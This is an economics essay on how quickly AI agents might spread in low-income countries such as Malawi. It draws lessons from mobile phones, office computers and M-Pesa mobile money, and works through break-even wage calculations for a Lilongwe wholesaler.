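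The staggered arrival makes this strong evidence for Kerala, but it is weaker evidence for other places. Fafchamps and Minten (2012), in *Impact of SMS-Based Agricultural Information on Indian Farmers*, gave farmers in the Indian state of Maharashtra a text-message service with market prices and weather, in an experiment covering 100 villages. They found no significant effect on the prices farmers received. Burrell and Oreglia (2015), in *The Myth of Market Price Information*, argue that development agencies relied too heavily on the Kerala result. In their fieldwork in Uganda and China, long-standing relations with buyers often mattered more than the day's price. The Kerala crews lacked almost nothing but information. Their fish would rot by evening, and they had engines and several beaches within reach, so they could act on a phone call at once.

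### Computers in firms and schools

Computers have reached many workplaces, but most people who work there do not use them every day. In the six developing economies covered by the World Bank's 2026 survey of firms, more than 70 percent of small firms (those with 5 to 19 workers) used standard business software such as Excel. Only 27 percent of workers in small firms used a computer every day, compared with 32 percent in larger firms. Many of the rest do physical work and would have little use for one.

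*Bridging the Technological Divide* (Cirera, Comin and Cruz, 2022) draws on a World Bank survey designed to show this difference. For each task, such as keeping accounts or taking payments, interviewers asked firms which technologies they used at all and which one they used most. A firm that owns accounting software but keeps its main accounts in a notebook therefore counts as having the software but not using it intensively. The survey is one of the few of its kind to cover low-income economies, and its 11 countries include Malawi and Burkina Faso. The book finds that access to technology is not enough, and that many firms in developing countries lag in adopting it.

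The same survey in Ceará, a state in north-eastern Brazil, found that most firms still relied on pre-digital methods for administration, marketing, sales, payments and quality control, and that smaller firms were further behind (*Firm-Level Technology Adoption in the State of Ceara in Brazil*). These methods persisted even though Brazil is an upper-middle-income country where computers had been on sale for decades.

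Donors and governments can deliver laptops to schools in a single term, as One Laptop per Child did in several countries. But according to the World Bank, 32 percent of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no regular electricity and 68 percent have no consistent internet access. Teachers also have to change their lessons before laptops are of much use. In rich countries, too, factories had to redesign their layouts before they benefited much from electric power, and offices took years to change their procedures around computers.

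### Which comparison fits an AI agent

An AI agent can resemble a phone or an office computer, depending on how it is delivered. The scores below are judgements about typical products, and a well-designed product could score better.

| Feature | Basic phone | Agent reached by phone | Agent in a firm's software | Agent on local equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small payments in advance | Yes | Possible, if the seller charges through airtime | Rarely, as most sellers want a monthly subscription | No, the owner must buy the equipment first |
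| Keeps working through long power cuts | Yes, for days | Yes on a basic phone, about a day on a smartphone | Only while the laptop and connection last | Only with its own power supply |
| No need to read | Yes | Yes by voice, no by text | No | Partly, but someone needs training |
| Useful from the first try | Yes | Yes for advice, less so for business tasks | No, it needs accurate records first | Sometimes, as with a medical scanner |

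*Under Development* argues that AI will not repeat the success of phones because it depends on complements that poor countries lack, such as good data and capable management. This is persuasive for agents that work inside a firm's software, but it seems too strong for a voice service on a basic phone, which shares nearly all the phone's advantages and runs on handsets many people already own.

AI agents delivered by phone still may not bring the benefits that phones did. In Kenya, an AI assistant on WhatsApp advised small business owners on stock, customers and marketing. The World Bank reports that it helped only those whose businesses were already doing well and who were better at choosing which advice to follow. People didn't need that kind of judgement to benefit from a phone call. Callers can also tell immediately when a call fails, whereas an agent can give a wrong price in fluent Chichewa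 and the customer may not find out for a week.

Phones are therefore the best comparison when an agent answers a question, the user can act on the answer alone, and a mistake is easy to spot and does little harm. Computers are a better comparison when an agent has to read and edit a firm's records, or when several people must change how they work to accommodate it. Most of the work that makes AI agents more valuable than chatbots is of this second kind.

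Both comparisons apply to the wholesaler in Lilongwe. A shopkeeper who orders sugar by text message needs nothing new and could start the day the service opens. But the owner first has to move the stock book and credit ledger off paper, keep them accurate, and persuade the stock-keeper to record every sack. Shopkeepers might adopt the service as quickly as people adopted phones, but they can't start until the wholesaler has made these changes, which are slow, like the changes businesses made to use computers.

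### A first number for firms like the wholesaler

These results can give a rough base rate. In the United States, 24 percent of firms now use agents or process automation. The earlier guess for Malawi was about 3 percent, which makes the gap about eight-fold.

If catching up at 4 percent a year means that the logarithm of the gap shrinks by 4 percent annually, the logarithm halves in about 17 years. An eight-fold gap would then become a 2.8-fold one, the square root of eight. Comin and colleagues found that countries caught up three times as fast on technologies dating from after 1925 as on older ones. If 4 percent is the average of the two groups, the rate for the newer group is between 4 and 12 percent, and the logarithm would halve in about 6 to 17 years. The slower end is the safer assumption because agents in firms resemble office computers more than phones.

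If the American share had reached 60 percent by then, which is an assumption, a 2.8-fold gap would put Malawi at 21 percent. That is probably too high, because it ignores the tendency of adoption to level off early. In the country at the 10th percentile, computer use settled at about a quarter of the Western level, which would mean 15 percent here. Even that may be too high, because it doesn't account for Malawi's low income. A forecaster could reasonably start by assuming that 15 percent of firms, or slightly fewer, will have any agent in the early 2040s. The share that let an agent run their orders and stock would be smaller.

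## What mobile money shows about institutions

Anyone who uses computer adoption as the base rate for AI agents assumes that weak institutions will slow agents about as much as they slowed office software. Mobile money shows that such a forecast can be badly wrong in either direction. Mobile money spread quickly in countries where most adults had never had a bank account, even though holding people's savings would seem to require sound banks and courts. Kenya's service, M-Pesa, then failed in South Africa, which had some of the strongest banks on the continent.

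### How a transfer works

Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company, launched M-Pesa in March 2007. Suppose a taxi driver in Nairobi wants to send 3,000 shillings, a typical amount in the early days, to his mother in a village. The steps below follow *Mobile Money* (Jack and Suri, 2011).

1. The driver registers at an outlet by showing his identity card. Safaricom opens an account in his name on his phone's SIM card.
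2. He gives the shopkeeper cash. The shopkeeper sends the same amount of electronic money, known as e-float, from the outlet's phone to his. Deposits are free.
3. He sends the e-float to his mother's number by text message. Safaricom charges him a flat fee, which was about 40 US cents at the time.
4. His mother visits an outlet near her home, shows her identity card, sends the e-float to that shopkeeper's phone and takes the cash. Withdrawing $100 cost about $1.

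No banknotes travel from Nairobi to the village. Outlets buy e-float from Safaricom or from customers, and Safaricom keeps the money it receives for e-float in commercial banks. Each shilling of e-float should therefore be backed by a shilling in a bank, whether an outlet or a customer owns the e-float. When the driver makes his deposit, he gains e-float, the shopkeeper loses the same amount, and the notes go into the shop's till.

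At first, customers' money had little legal protection, and they relied more on Safaricom's reputation. Safaricom called the bank accounts holding the money trust accounts, but Jack and Suri report that they worked much like ordinary current accounts, with no restrictions on the company's access. At one point a single bank held all the money.

Most outlets are existing businesses, such as grocers, chemists and airtime sellers, according to VoxDev's review *Mobile Money*. A village outlet where most customers collect transfers can run out of cash, while a city outlet that takes mostly deposits can run out of electronic money (e-float). Safaricom therefore organised outlets into groups, and originally required each group to operate in at least three places, so that a surplus in one could cover a shortage in another. A head office or an intermediary company moves money between the outlets in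 a group and deals with Safaricom.

Safaricom pays outlets a commission on every deposit and withdrawal. The commission is a smaller percentage of larger amounts, so a shopkeeper earns more when a customer splits one withdrawal into two, and some shopkeepers reportedly persuaded customers to do this. As the network grew, the share of users who said their outlet had asked for identification rose from 77 percent in 2008 to 95 percent in 2009. The share who trusted their outlet rose from 65 to 95 percent, but the first survey asked about the nearest outlet and the second about the last two transactions. People presumably go back to outlets they trust, which would exaggerate the improvement.

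In 2008, about 14 percent of users had faced a delay in withdrawing money because an outlet had no cash, and about 2 percent because Safaricom's network was down. A year later, these shares were about 5 and 8 percent, making network outages the main cause of delay. The number of outlets had roughly quadrupled in between, so Safaricom had largely solved the problem of getting cash to the right shop.

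### Why it spread in Kenya

Jack and Suri surveyed 3,000 households in September 2008 and reached 2,016 of them again in 2009. Among those 2,016, the share with at least one M-Pesa user rose from 43 to 69 percent. The survey left out remote areas with 8 percent of the population, so the national figures were probably slightly lower, but adoption was still very fast for a service less than three years old.

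Demand for a way to send money was already strong. Many Kenyans had moved to cities and were sending money home, as Mas and Morawczynski (2009) point out in *Designing Mobile Money Services*. In 2006 only about 19 percent of adults used a bank account or an insurance product. Other ways to send money included carrying cash on long and sometimes dangerous bus journeys. M-Pesa's users told Jack and Suri that the service was faster, cheaper, safer and more reliable than what they had used before.

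Safaricom also had nearly 80 percent of the mobile market. This mattered because a payment service is only useful if the recipient can receive the money. If two phone users are picked at random, the chance that both are customers of a company with an 80 percent share is 64 percent. For one of four equal companies, it is about 6 percent. People don't choose recipients at random, and M-Pesa users could send money to non-users for a higher fee, but a dominant company still had a large head start.

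The Central Bank of Kenya let M-Pesa launch before writing rules for it. After a partly donor-funded pilot, the bank gave Safaricom a letter of no objection in early 2007. Safaricom stressed that M-Pesa was not a bank, and the service at first paid no interest and made no loans. Parliament passed a payments law in 2011, and detailed regulations followed in 2014. Allowing the service before regulating it was good policy but also a gamble, because most Kenyan households came to depend on balances that the law barely protected. If Safaricom or its bank had failed in 2009, other countries would probably have concluded that regulators should write rules before allowing trials.

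M-Pesa at first gained customers faster than outlets. The number of users per outlet rose from 200 to 1,000 in its first year, then fell to about 600 by mid-2009 as more shops joined. In 2009, 60 percent of non-users said they didn't own a phone, while only 1 percent blamed a lack of outlets and 3 percent a lack of trust. Use among the poorest quarter of households rose from 19 to 40 percent in a year, but was still below the 93 percent in the richest quarter.

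One country's success can't show how much each of these conditions contributed. Countries that lacked some of them offer a rough check.

### Where it spread late or failed

In 2009, Nigeria's central bank issued rules that allowed banks and independent companies to run mobile money services but barred phone companies from leading them. In the World Bank's 2017 Findex survey, 6 percent of Nigerian adults had a mobile-money account, compared with 73 percent in Kenya. Average incomes in the two countries were not far apart, so income alone would not have predicted the twelve-fold gap.

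Nigeria began to loosen its rules in 2018, and in 2022 the two largest phone companies, MTN and Airtel, launched services through specially licensed subsidiaries. The number of outlets rose from 83,500 in 2018 to 1.3 million in 2022. *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026) attributes this growth to easier licensing of outlets and the entry of companies other than banks. Mobile-money companies handled 71.5 trillion naira in 2024 (Nairametrics, *Mobile money fuels record financial inclusion in Nigeria, other developing economies*, 2025), 53 percent more than in 2023 (National Daily, *Mobile money fuels record growth in formal savings across developing economies*). But prices also rose by about a third over the same period.

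The ban on phone companies can't fully explain Nigeria's slow start. Nairametrics names PalmPay, OPay and Paga among the companies behind the recent growth. None of them is a phone company, and the 2009 rules already allowed independent firms like them. The ban probably delayed mobile money by several years, because it kept out the companies that already had the customers and the airtime sellers. But better-funded independent firms also contributed to the recovery, as did a severe shortage of banknotes in early 2023 that drove Nigerians to electronic payments.

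M-Pesa failed in South Africa mostly because it offered little that people couldn't already get. Vodacom, Safaricom's sister company, launched it there in 2010 with a partner bank, because only banks could take deposits. Vodacom hoped for ten million users but had about 76,000 active ones when it closed the service in 2016. More than half of South African adults already had an account in 2011, and supermarkets offered cheap transfers. South Africans took up some other phone-based services, many of them from banks, and 19 percent had a mobile-money account by 2017. North Africa may be similar. In the countries there that offered mobile money, only about 5 percent of adults had it in 2022, according to the World Bank (2025). Other digital payment methods have since expanded.

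Storchi's report also blames strict rules for holding back mobile money in Uganda, where only 434 of 580 registered outlets in key districts were active by 2022. This evidence is weak because 75 percent is about twice the worldwide share of outlets active in a given month, and Uganda has one of the highest rates of account ownership of any low-income economy. The report also comes from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, which has an interest in lighter regulation. Its Tanzanian example is more persuasive. After Tanzania ended exclusive arrangements and authorised companies other than banks to issue electronic money, outlets grew from 2,757 in 2008 to 280,675 in 2016.

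### What it did for households

Cheap transfers should help most when something goes wrong, because relatives far away can send money at once. Jack and Suri (2014) tested this in *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs*, using a panel of Kenyan households to compare how consumption changed after a shock such as an illness or a lost job. Consumption fell by 7 percent in households without M-Pesa but didn't measurably fall in households that used it, which also received more money from a wider range of people.

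M-Pesa users were richer from the start, and in 2008 they were twice as likely as non-users to have a bank account, so they might have coped better anyway. The researchers addressed this partly by comparing each household with itself over time. They also used the growth of the outlet network, since a household has little control over whether a nearby shop becomes an outlet. Their findings are some of the best evidence that mobile money does more than replace other ways of sending cash.

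In *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money*, Suri and Jack (2016) followed about 1,600 households until 2014 and compared those that had gained many nearby outlets in the early years with those that had gained few. Households with better access later had higher consumption, especially those headed by women. From these results, Suri and Jack estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households nationwide, or 2 percent of the total, out of poverty and had helped 185,000 women move from farming into business.

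Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019) criticize these estimates in *Is Fin-Tech the New Panacea for Poverty Alleviation and Local Development?* They argue that the study counts new businesses but leaves out those that fail or lose customers to the newcomers, as well as rising household debt and the profits that flow to foreign shareholders.

The point about lost customers is important. If new traders near outlets take business from traders in places with few outlets, the comparison counts both the first group's gain and the second group's loss as a benefit of M-Pesa. Debt matters too, because a household that borrows can consume more for a while without being better off. The profits are less relevant, since they affect how much Kenya gained as a whole but not whether these households consumed more. The estimate that M-Pesa moved 194,000 households out of poverty is therefore much less certain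 than the finding about shocks, which doesn't depend on scaling up a local comparison. Even if the estimate is right, a service that reached more than two-thirds of households moved one in fifty out of poverty, so wide adoption of AI agents would not necessarily bring large gains for the poor.

### Where mobile money stands now

Storchi counts 2.3 billion registered mobile money accounts worldwide in 2025, but only 593 million used in the past month. Sub-Saharan Africa had 341 million of these active accounts and handled $1.4 trillion of the $2.1 trillion in transactions. Of 30 million registered outlets, 11 million were active. Treating registrations as adoption would overstate the number of accounts in regular use about four-fold, and forecasters will need to be at least as cautious about sign-ups for AI agents.

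Surveys of people avoid double-counting those with several accounts. The World Bank's *The Global Findex Database 2025* (2025) reports that 40 percent of adults in sub-Saharan Africa had a mobile-money account in 2024, up 13 percentage points from 2021. For 20 percent of adults, it was their only account. The table gives the World Bank's figures for five countries, and its first row covers all accounts, including bank accounts.

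| Share of adults in 2024, % | Kenya | South Africa | Uganda | Nigeria | Malawi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has any financial account | 90 | 81 | 73 | 63 | 50 |
| Made or received a digital payment | 89 | 67 | 71 | 54 | 49 |
| Owns a mobile phone | 93 | 87 | 79 | 84 | 59 |
| Used the internet in the past three months | 60 | 68 | 38 | 38 | 21 |

In Malawi and 18 other economies, all in sub-Saharan Africa, people whose only account is with a mobile-money service outnumber those who hold one at a bank or similar institution. More than twice as many Malawian adults have an account as use the internet. Mobile money was able to spread this far because it works by text message on basic phones.

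Governments can still disrupt an established service. Ghana introduced a 1.5 percent tax on electronic transfers in May 2022, cut it to 1 percent in January 2023 and abolished it in April 2025. According to Storchi, surveys found that people used mobile money less or split payments to avoid the tax, and the tax raised much less than the government had first hoped, though the total value of transactions kept growing.

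### What mobile money got round, and what it still needs

Mobile money made bank branches unnecessary for most everyday purposes by using existing shops. It also reduced the need to carry cash, so a taxi driver whose passengers pay by phone carries less that a robber could take. Some of the risk of robbery moved to those shops, which must keep cash on hand. Fraud has also become a serious problem.

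Mobile money got around weak courts by avoiding debt. Senders can't transfer money they don't have, so neither Safaricom nor the recipient ever needs to sue them for it. Kenyans also borrow often over mobile money, and 32 percent of adults did so in 2024. But lenders have to rely on people paying later, so they keep the sums small. In Storchi's survey of providers, 79 percent of those offering credit made loans of up to $20, while only 30 percent had loans designed for small businesses.

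Mobile money still needs institutions, but it concentrates that need in a few places, which is much easier for a poor country to manage. Customers don't have to judge the honesty of thousands of shopkeepers if one company selects them, pays them and can cut them off. The central bank can watch a handful of companies and the banks that hold their money, even if it could never inspect every village shop. The system still requires trustworthy companies and regulators, and power for the cell towers.

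Mobile money also requires identification, which is easier to get in some poor countries than in others. M-Pesa benefited from a national identity card that nearly every Kenyan adult already held. In Uganda, 79 percent of adults without identification told the World Bank they had trouble buying a SIM card, as did 67 percent in Tanzania. Across sub-Saharan Africa, 15 percent of adults without any account said missing documents kept them from opening a mobile-money account.

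### A test for AI agents

The Kenyan and South African experiences suggest asking whether an AI agent relieves a constraint that actually holds its users back. Nigeria's experience suggests asking which organizations users would trust to stand behind the agent, and whether regulations allow those organizations to do so. Good technology doesn't settle either question. M-Pesa was much the same product in Johannesburg as in Nairobi, but the outcomes differed.

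Earlier AI projects in Africa, though simpler than AI agents, provide mixed evidence. Björkegren and Blumenstock (2023), in *Technology for Development*, describe how Togo's government used satellite images and phone records to find its poorest residents during the pandemic and paid them by mobile money. The government lacked a good way to find those people quickly, and it could back the payments itself. It also worked with researchers who interviewed tens of thousands of recipients to fit the system to local ideas of poverty. In Sierra Leone, a local organisation offered teachers a chatbot designed for the national curriculum and for poor connections. Access to advice was evidently not enough, since many teachers couldn't at first phrase questions that produced useful answers, and only some came to use the chatbot regularly.

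It is harder to earn users' trust in an AI agent than in a mobile money transfer, because the agent's mistakes are harder to spot. A well-known local company could vouch for the agent, handle complaints in Chichewa and refund customers for mistakes, but its liability would be larger and vaguer than a phone company's for transferring money.

The Lilongwe wholesaler's payment reminders may pass the first test, because many of its customers already pay by mobile money. A shopkeeper who has forgotten a bill could settle it within a minute of receiving the message. But a shopkeeper who hasn't yet sold the goods can't pay, however well the AI agent words the reminder. The owner could find out which problem is more common by calling the last twenty customers who paid late.

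The wholesaler's owner would have to trust a foreign software company, but the shopkeepers would not, because they already know the wholesaler. If the AI agent bills the wrong shop or promises sugar that isn't in stock, a vendor charging an assumed $20 a month has little reason to fix the mistake for one customer in Malawi. One of the country's mobile-money operators would be a more convincing seller. It could take payment in kwacha from the firm's existing account, it has outlets where the owner can complain, and the central bank can threaten its licence. If an operator offered such a product, the spread of mobile money would become a better guide to agent adoption than the spread of office computers, at least for orders and reminders.

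## Wages: when an agent is cheaper than a worker

Even if a mobile-money operator sold a trustworthy AI agent in Lilongwe, the wholesaler's owner would still have to work out whether it cost less than the clerks. An American firm can often answer that quickly because its clerks are expensive. In Malawi the answer depends on the agent's price and other sums, all well under a dollar.

### The break-even wage

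The break-even wage is the wage above which an agent is cheaper than a worker. Finding it means comparing the full cost of one task, such as checking a morning's orders against the stock book, when a worker does it and when an agent does it.

A worker who earns w dollars an hour and needs h hours costs wh. The agent has a price per task, a. If p is the added chance that the agent makes a costly error, compared with the worker, and L is the loss from that error, then errors add pL to its average cost. Someone also spends s hours checking the agent's output, which costs ws at the same wage. The two methods cost the same when:

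wh = a + pL + ws

Collecting the wage terms and dividing by h − s gives the break-even wage:

w* = (a + pL) / (h − s)

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent costs $0.60 per task, adds a 2 percent chance of a $20 loss, and replaces an hour of work but needs 15 minutes of checking. Errors cost $0.40 per task on average, so the agent costs $1.00 before checking and saves 45 minutes of labor. It is therefore cheaper than a worker only if the wage is above $1.33 an hour.

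| Change to the example | Break-even wage |
|---|---|
| None | $1.33 |
| The agent's price falls 13-fold | $0.60 |
| The agent is free | $0.53 |
| Checking takes half an hour | $2.00 |
| The added chance of an error is 5 percent | $2.13 |
| The agent is free, but the added chance of an error is 5 percent | $1.33 |

Even if the agent were free, its errors would make it more expensive than a worker who earns less than $0.53 an hour. If checking the agent's work takes as long as doing the task, the agent isn't cheaper at any wage.

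The formula also assumes that the checker earns the same as the worker, but in a small firm the checker is often the owner. If the owner's time is worth twice the clerk's, 15 minutes of checking costs as much as 30 minutes of the clerk's work, and the break-even wage rises to $2.00.

The error rate is the hardest input to estimate. It could even be negative, since clerks make mistakes too. Agents' results vary widely between tasks that sound equally technical. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Taking grocery orders is much easier than any of these tasks, and a failed order does little harm if someone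 notices in time. But an agent's general reputation is a poor guide to p for a particular job, so the owner needs to test it on the firm's own past orders.

### Pay in Malawi, Kenya and the United States

*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, gives average American pay as $50,395 a year for clerical workers and $98,047 for professionals. The hourly pay in the table is based on a 2,080-hour year for the United States and a 208-hour month for Kenya and Malawi.

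| Worker | Pay per hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, United States | $47.14 | Fan and Nguyen |
| Clerical worker, United States | $24.23 | Fan and Nguyen |
| Accountant, Kenya | $4.81 | $1,000 a month (assumed) |
| Clerk, Kenya | $1.44 | $300 a month (assumed) |
| Accountant, Malawi | $2.75 official rate, $0.96 black-market rate | K1,000,000 a month (assumed) |
| Clerk, Malawi | $0.76 official rate, $0.26 black-market rate | K275,000 a month, the middle of ACCIÓ's range |

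The American clerk earns 18 times the break-even wage, so the agent would be cheaper even if it were far less reliable than the example assumes. The Kenyan clerk earns just above the break-even wage, and a 10 percent pay cut would make the clerk cheaper than the agent. The Malawian clerk earns less than the break-even wage at either exchange rate. Whether the Malawian accountant earns more or less than it depends on the exchange rate, although an accountant's mistakes probably cost more than $20.

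### How fast prices are falling

The price of AI has fallen so quickly that a wage gap might seem to matter for only a year or two. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the lowest price of reaching a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year across five tests of mathematics, science and games. On a test of PhD-level science questions, the price of scoring 75 percent fell in less than 18 months from about $0.30 a question, in January 2025, to $0.0004.

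If price were the only cost, the break-even wage would fall in step with it. An agent that had just become cheaper than a $20-an-hour worker would need a further 20-fold price cut to compete with a $1-an-hour worker. The wait would be:

log 20 / log 13 = 1.2 years

The other costs make the wait longer. With the example's error and checking costs, a firm could pay up to $14.60 per task for an agent that replaces the $20 worker, but only $0.35 for one that replaces the $1 worker. This 42-fold difference takes about 1.5 years to close. With a 5 percent chance of error, no price is low enough to justify replacing the $1 worker, because the errors alone cost more than the saved wages.

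Whether and when an agent becomes cheaper than the clerk in Lilongwe depends heavily on the exchange rate. At the official rate, the agent's price would have to fall from $0.60 to about $0.17, which takes six months if prices fall 13-fold a year. At the black-market rate, the clerk earns less than $0.53 an hour, and no price cut alone would be enough if each error costs $20. If each error instead costs a fixed K35,000, which is only $7 at the black-market rate, the wait is about 11 months. Losses on imported goods are probably tied to the dollar, while the cost of a wasted delivery trip is mostly in kwacha.

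Other researchers find much slower price falls.

| Measure | Yearly fall in price | Years to fall 20-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 1.2 |
| Roodman and Bye, two years after models first reach a score | 4.7-fold | 1.9 |
| *The Price of Progress*, for a given test score | 5- to 10-fold | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, adjusted for quality | 71 percent | 2.4 |
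| Zhu, list prices adjusted for quality | about 40 percent | 5.9 |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, average price paid | 17 percent | 16 |

Epoch AI and *The Price of Progress* (2025) both track the price of the cheapest model that is good enough, which is the right measure for a buyer willing to keep switching models. Zhu (2026), by contrast, covers the whole market for text and code models from January 2025 to July 2026 in *The Price of Intelligence*. He finds that the price of an existing model barely changes and that nearly all the savings come from new models that do more for a similar price. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) similarly finds that capability became much cheaper, while the average price buyers paid per unit of text fell by only 17 percent a year.

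None of these figures is the price of a completed task, because an agent might need several attempts or produce far more text than a chatbot would. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and couldn't establish that it had fallen. He had this data for only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices, so his finding doesn't contradict Epoch AI's.

The wholesaler would probably buy a packaged product whose seller improves the model without changing the price, which can help as much as a price cut. If the price stayed at $0.60 but the added chance of an error fell to 0.5 percent and checking time fell to five minutes, the break-even wage would be $0.76, about what the clerk earns at the official rate. Forecasters should therefore watch error rates and checking time in low-wage countries at least as closely as prices.

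### Subscriptions and heavy use

Many AI companies charge a monthly subscription, so the price per task depends on how much the customer uses it. If the wholesaler's 300 hours a month of orders, stock and reminders were 300 one-hour tasks, an agent at the assumed $20 a month would cost under 7 cents per task, which would already give the owner most of the benefit of a 13-fold price cut.

| Monthly cost of the 300 tasks | Official rate | Black-market rate | Black-market rate, with errors costing K35,000 each |
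|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks alone | $227 | $79 | $79 |
| Agent: subscription | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Agent: errors | $120 | $120 | $42 |
| Agent: checking | $57 | $20 | $20 |
| Agent: total | $197 | $160 | $82 |

Errors are the agent's largest cost in every column. The owner would save $30 a month in the first, lose $81 in the second, and roughly break even in the third. The owner would realize the $30 saving only by cutting or reassigning the 225 hours of staff time that the agent frees each month. Those hours add up to slightly more than one person's job but are spread across three people. Power cuts, lost connections, theft and upkeep would add to the agent's cost.

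A $20 monthly subscription is less than an hour's pay for an American clerk, but for the clerk in Lilongwe it is 26 hours' pay at the official exchange rate and 76 at the black-market rate. A year's subscription would cost $240, a fifth of annual income per person in a country at the very top of the low-income group.

OpenAI's researchers are among the heaviest users of AI. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, about six times what an average American professional earns in a day. K4 million, or one percent of the wholesaler's annual sales, would not buy a single day of that use at either exchange rate. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the same use would cost $20 a month in about three years. But Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds that the value of the researchers'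 use has recently been growing much faster than prices fall.

Low-income countries could therefore catch up in the share of firms with an agent while falling further behind in depth of use. A rich firm can justify spending heavily on AI that makes an expensive employee a little more productive, but the wholesaler pays its employees too little for such a small gain to cover the spending.

### Does cheap labour slow mechanisation?

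Economic historians have long argued that firms mechanise sooner where workers are expensive. H. J. Habakkuk argued in *American and British Technology in the Nineteenth Century* (1962) that American manufacturers used more labour-saving machinery than British ones because plentiful farmland made workers scarce and costly. Robert Allen similarly argued in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that high wages and cheap coal made it worthwhile to invent and use machines in Britain. He estimated elsewhere that, because wages differed, a spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that spun many threads at once, returned about 38 percent a year in Britain and 2.5 percent in France, and lost money in India.

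Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider dispute the British part of this history in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019), which uses records of what hand spinners, mostly women and children, earned before the spinning jenny. Their pay was low and had not risen much, so expensive labour can't easily explain why spinning mechanised first. This is a strong objection to Allen's account of why inventors built the machines, but it matters less for Malawi, where firms would be deciding whether to use technology that already exists.

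Better evidence about when employers replace workers with machines comes from the American South. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu (2014) studied the Mississippi flood of 1927, which drove many Black farm workers out of the flooded counties. Landowners there later mechanised more than landowners in similar counties that had kept their workers. Because the flood reduced the supply of labour suddenly, the effect of scarce workers is easier to separate from other differences between rich and poor places.

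Low wages can also make labour look cheaper than it is. Gregory Clark (1987), in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?*, compared cotton mills around 1910 and found that one New England worker did as much as nearly six in India, China, Japan or Greece, often with similar machines. This difference erased much of the apparent advantage of low wages. In the break-even formula, lower output per worker means a larger h. If slow records and interruptions mean a clerk needs two hours for the task rather than one, the break-even wage in the example drops from $1.33 to $0.57. If they also double the checking time, it drops only to $0.67.

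A wholesaler can rent an AI agent by the month and cancel it, whereas a spinner had to buy a spinning jenny upfront. Loans are often expensive in poor countries, so cheap labour and the cost of borrowing both discouraged buying machines. Low wages should still delay the adoption of agents, but probably by less than they delayed factory machinery.

### When there is no worker to replace

The comparison with wages makes sense only if the firm could hire someone to do the task. The wholesaler has no accountant, and a village clinic may have no doctor. For such tasks the agent competes with leaving the work undone, so the wage saved drops out and the value of the work, v, takes its place. The agent is worth having if:

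v > a + pL + ws

Suppose an agent reviews the credit ledger each month and warns the owner about customers who are falling behind on payments. If its warnings prevent one K100,000 bad debt a month, they save the owner $20 even at the black-market rate, which is enough to cover the subscription, and that saving hardly depends on the clerks' low pay.

Professional skills are much scarcer in poor countries. Professionals make up 23 percent of workers in the United States and fewer than 5 percent in Tanzania, according to Fan and Nguyen. So even in a country with very low average wages, an agent could be valuable for many tasks. Some evidence also suggests that AI can pass on skill. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that an AI assistant raised productivity in a customer-service call centre by 15 percent on average, with the largest gains among less experienced staff.

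But where experts are scarce, an agent is both more valuable and harder to check. The call centre had experienced workers and supervisors who could catch bad advice. In a clinic without a doctor, nobody may notice if the agent recommends the wrong treatment, and the loss could be far more than $20. The AI assistant for small businesses in Kenya helped only the owners who were already doing well, which suggests that the ability to judge advice is also scarce. The case for replacing missing experts is strongest where users can easily see whether the advice worked, or where a mistake would do little harm. For example, an owner can check a warning about a late payer against the ledger in a minute.

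Data on actual use could show whether people in poor countries mainly use AI this way. Fan and Nguyen took a million conversations with Claude from each of several periods, matched them to occupational tasks, and estimated the hours that AI saved. They valued those hours at each country's own wages and scaled the result up to cover other AI products. The estimated saving in labour costs across 86 countries is $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of their combined GDP. The saving is 4.2 percent of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6 percent in middle-income countries and 0.1 percent in low-income ones.

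The total is very rough because Claude itself estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and other assumptions about the size of the market give totals from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. The gap between rich and poor countries is more informative. Low wages reduce both the value of the hours saved and GDP, so their effect on the ratio of the two largely cancels out. The roughly 40-fold gap in that ratio must therefore come mostly from people in low-income countries saving far fewer hours with AI.

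Fan and Nguyen also calculate an index of how concentrated the time savings are in better-paid occupations. It is 0 if the savings are spread in proportion to employment and approaches 1 if nearly all of them are in the highest-paid occupations. The index is 0.49 for the United States, 0.78 for Kenya and 0.98 for Tanzania. Fan and Nguyen conclude that in developing economies a small group of professionals receives almost all of the gains.

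The data don't quite show that the users are professionals, because Anthropic classifies the task and not the person. A shopkeeper who asks Claude to explain a tax rule could count as an accountant. We would also expect high scores if ordinary people were using AI in place of experts they can't find or afford. To protect privacy, Anthropic withholds tasks with very few conversations in a country, which removes much of the variety from the data for countries with little use. In 20 of the 81 countries with data for all three periods, every remaining conversation fell into a single occupational group. The index is good evidence that people in poor countries use Claude mostly for professional kinds of work, but it doesn't show whether those people are professionals.

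### Which jobs people hand to agents

In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) studied skill files, which are written instructions that tell an agent how to do a particular task. Chatbot conversations would not have shown whether anyone had handed over a whole task. They collected about 888,000 public skill files from GitHub and used a language model to compare each one with nearly 18,000 tasks from the American occupational database. An occupation scores high if its tasks closely resemble those in the skill files. Programmers scored highest of 748 occupations, at 0.191, and oral surgeons lowest, at 0.041.

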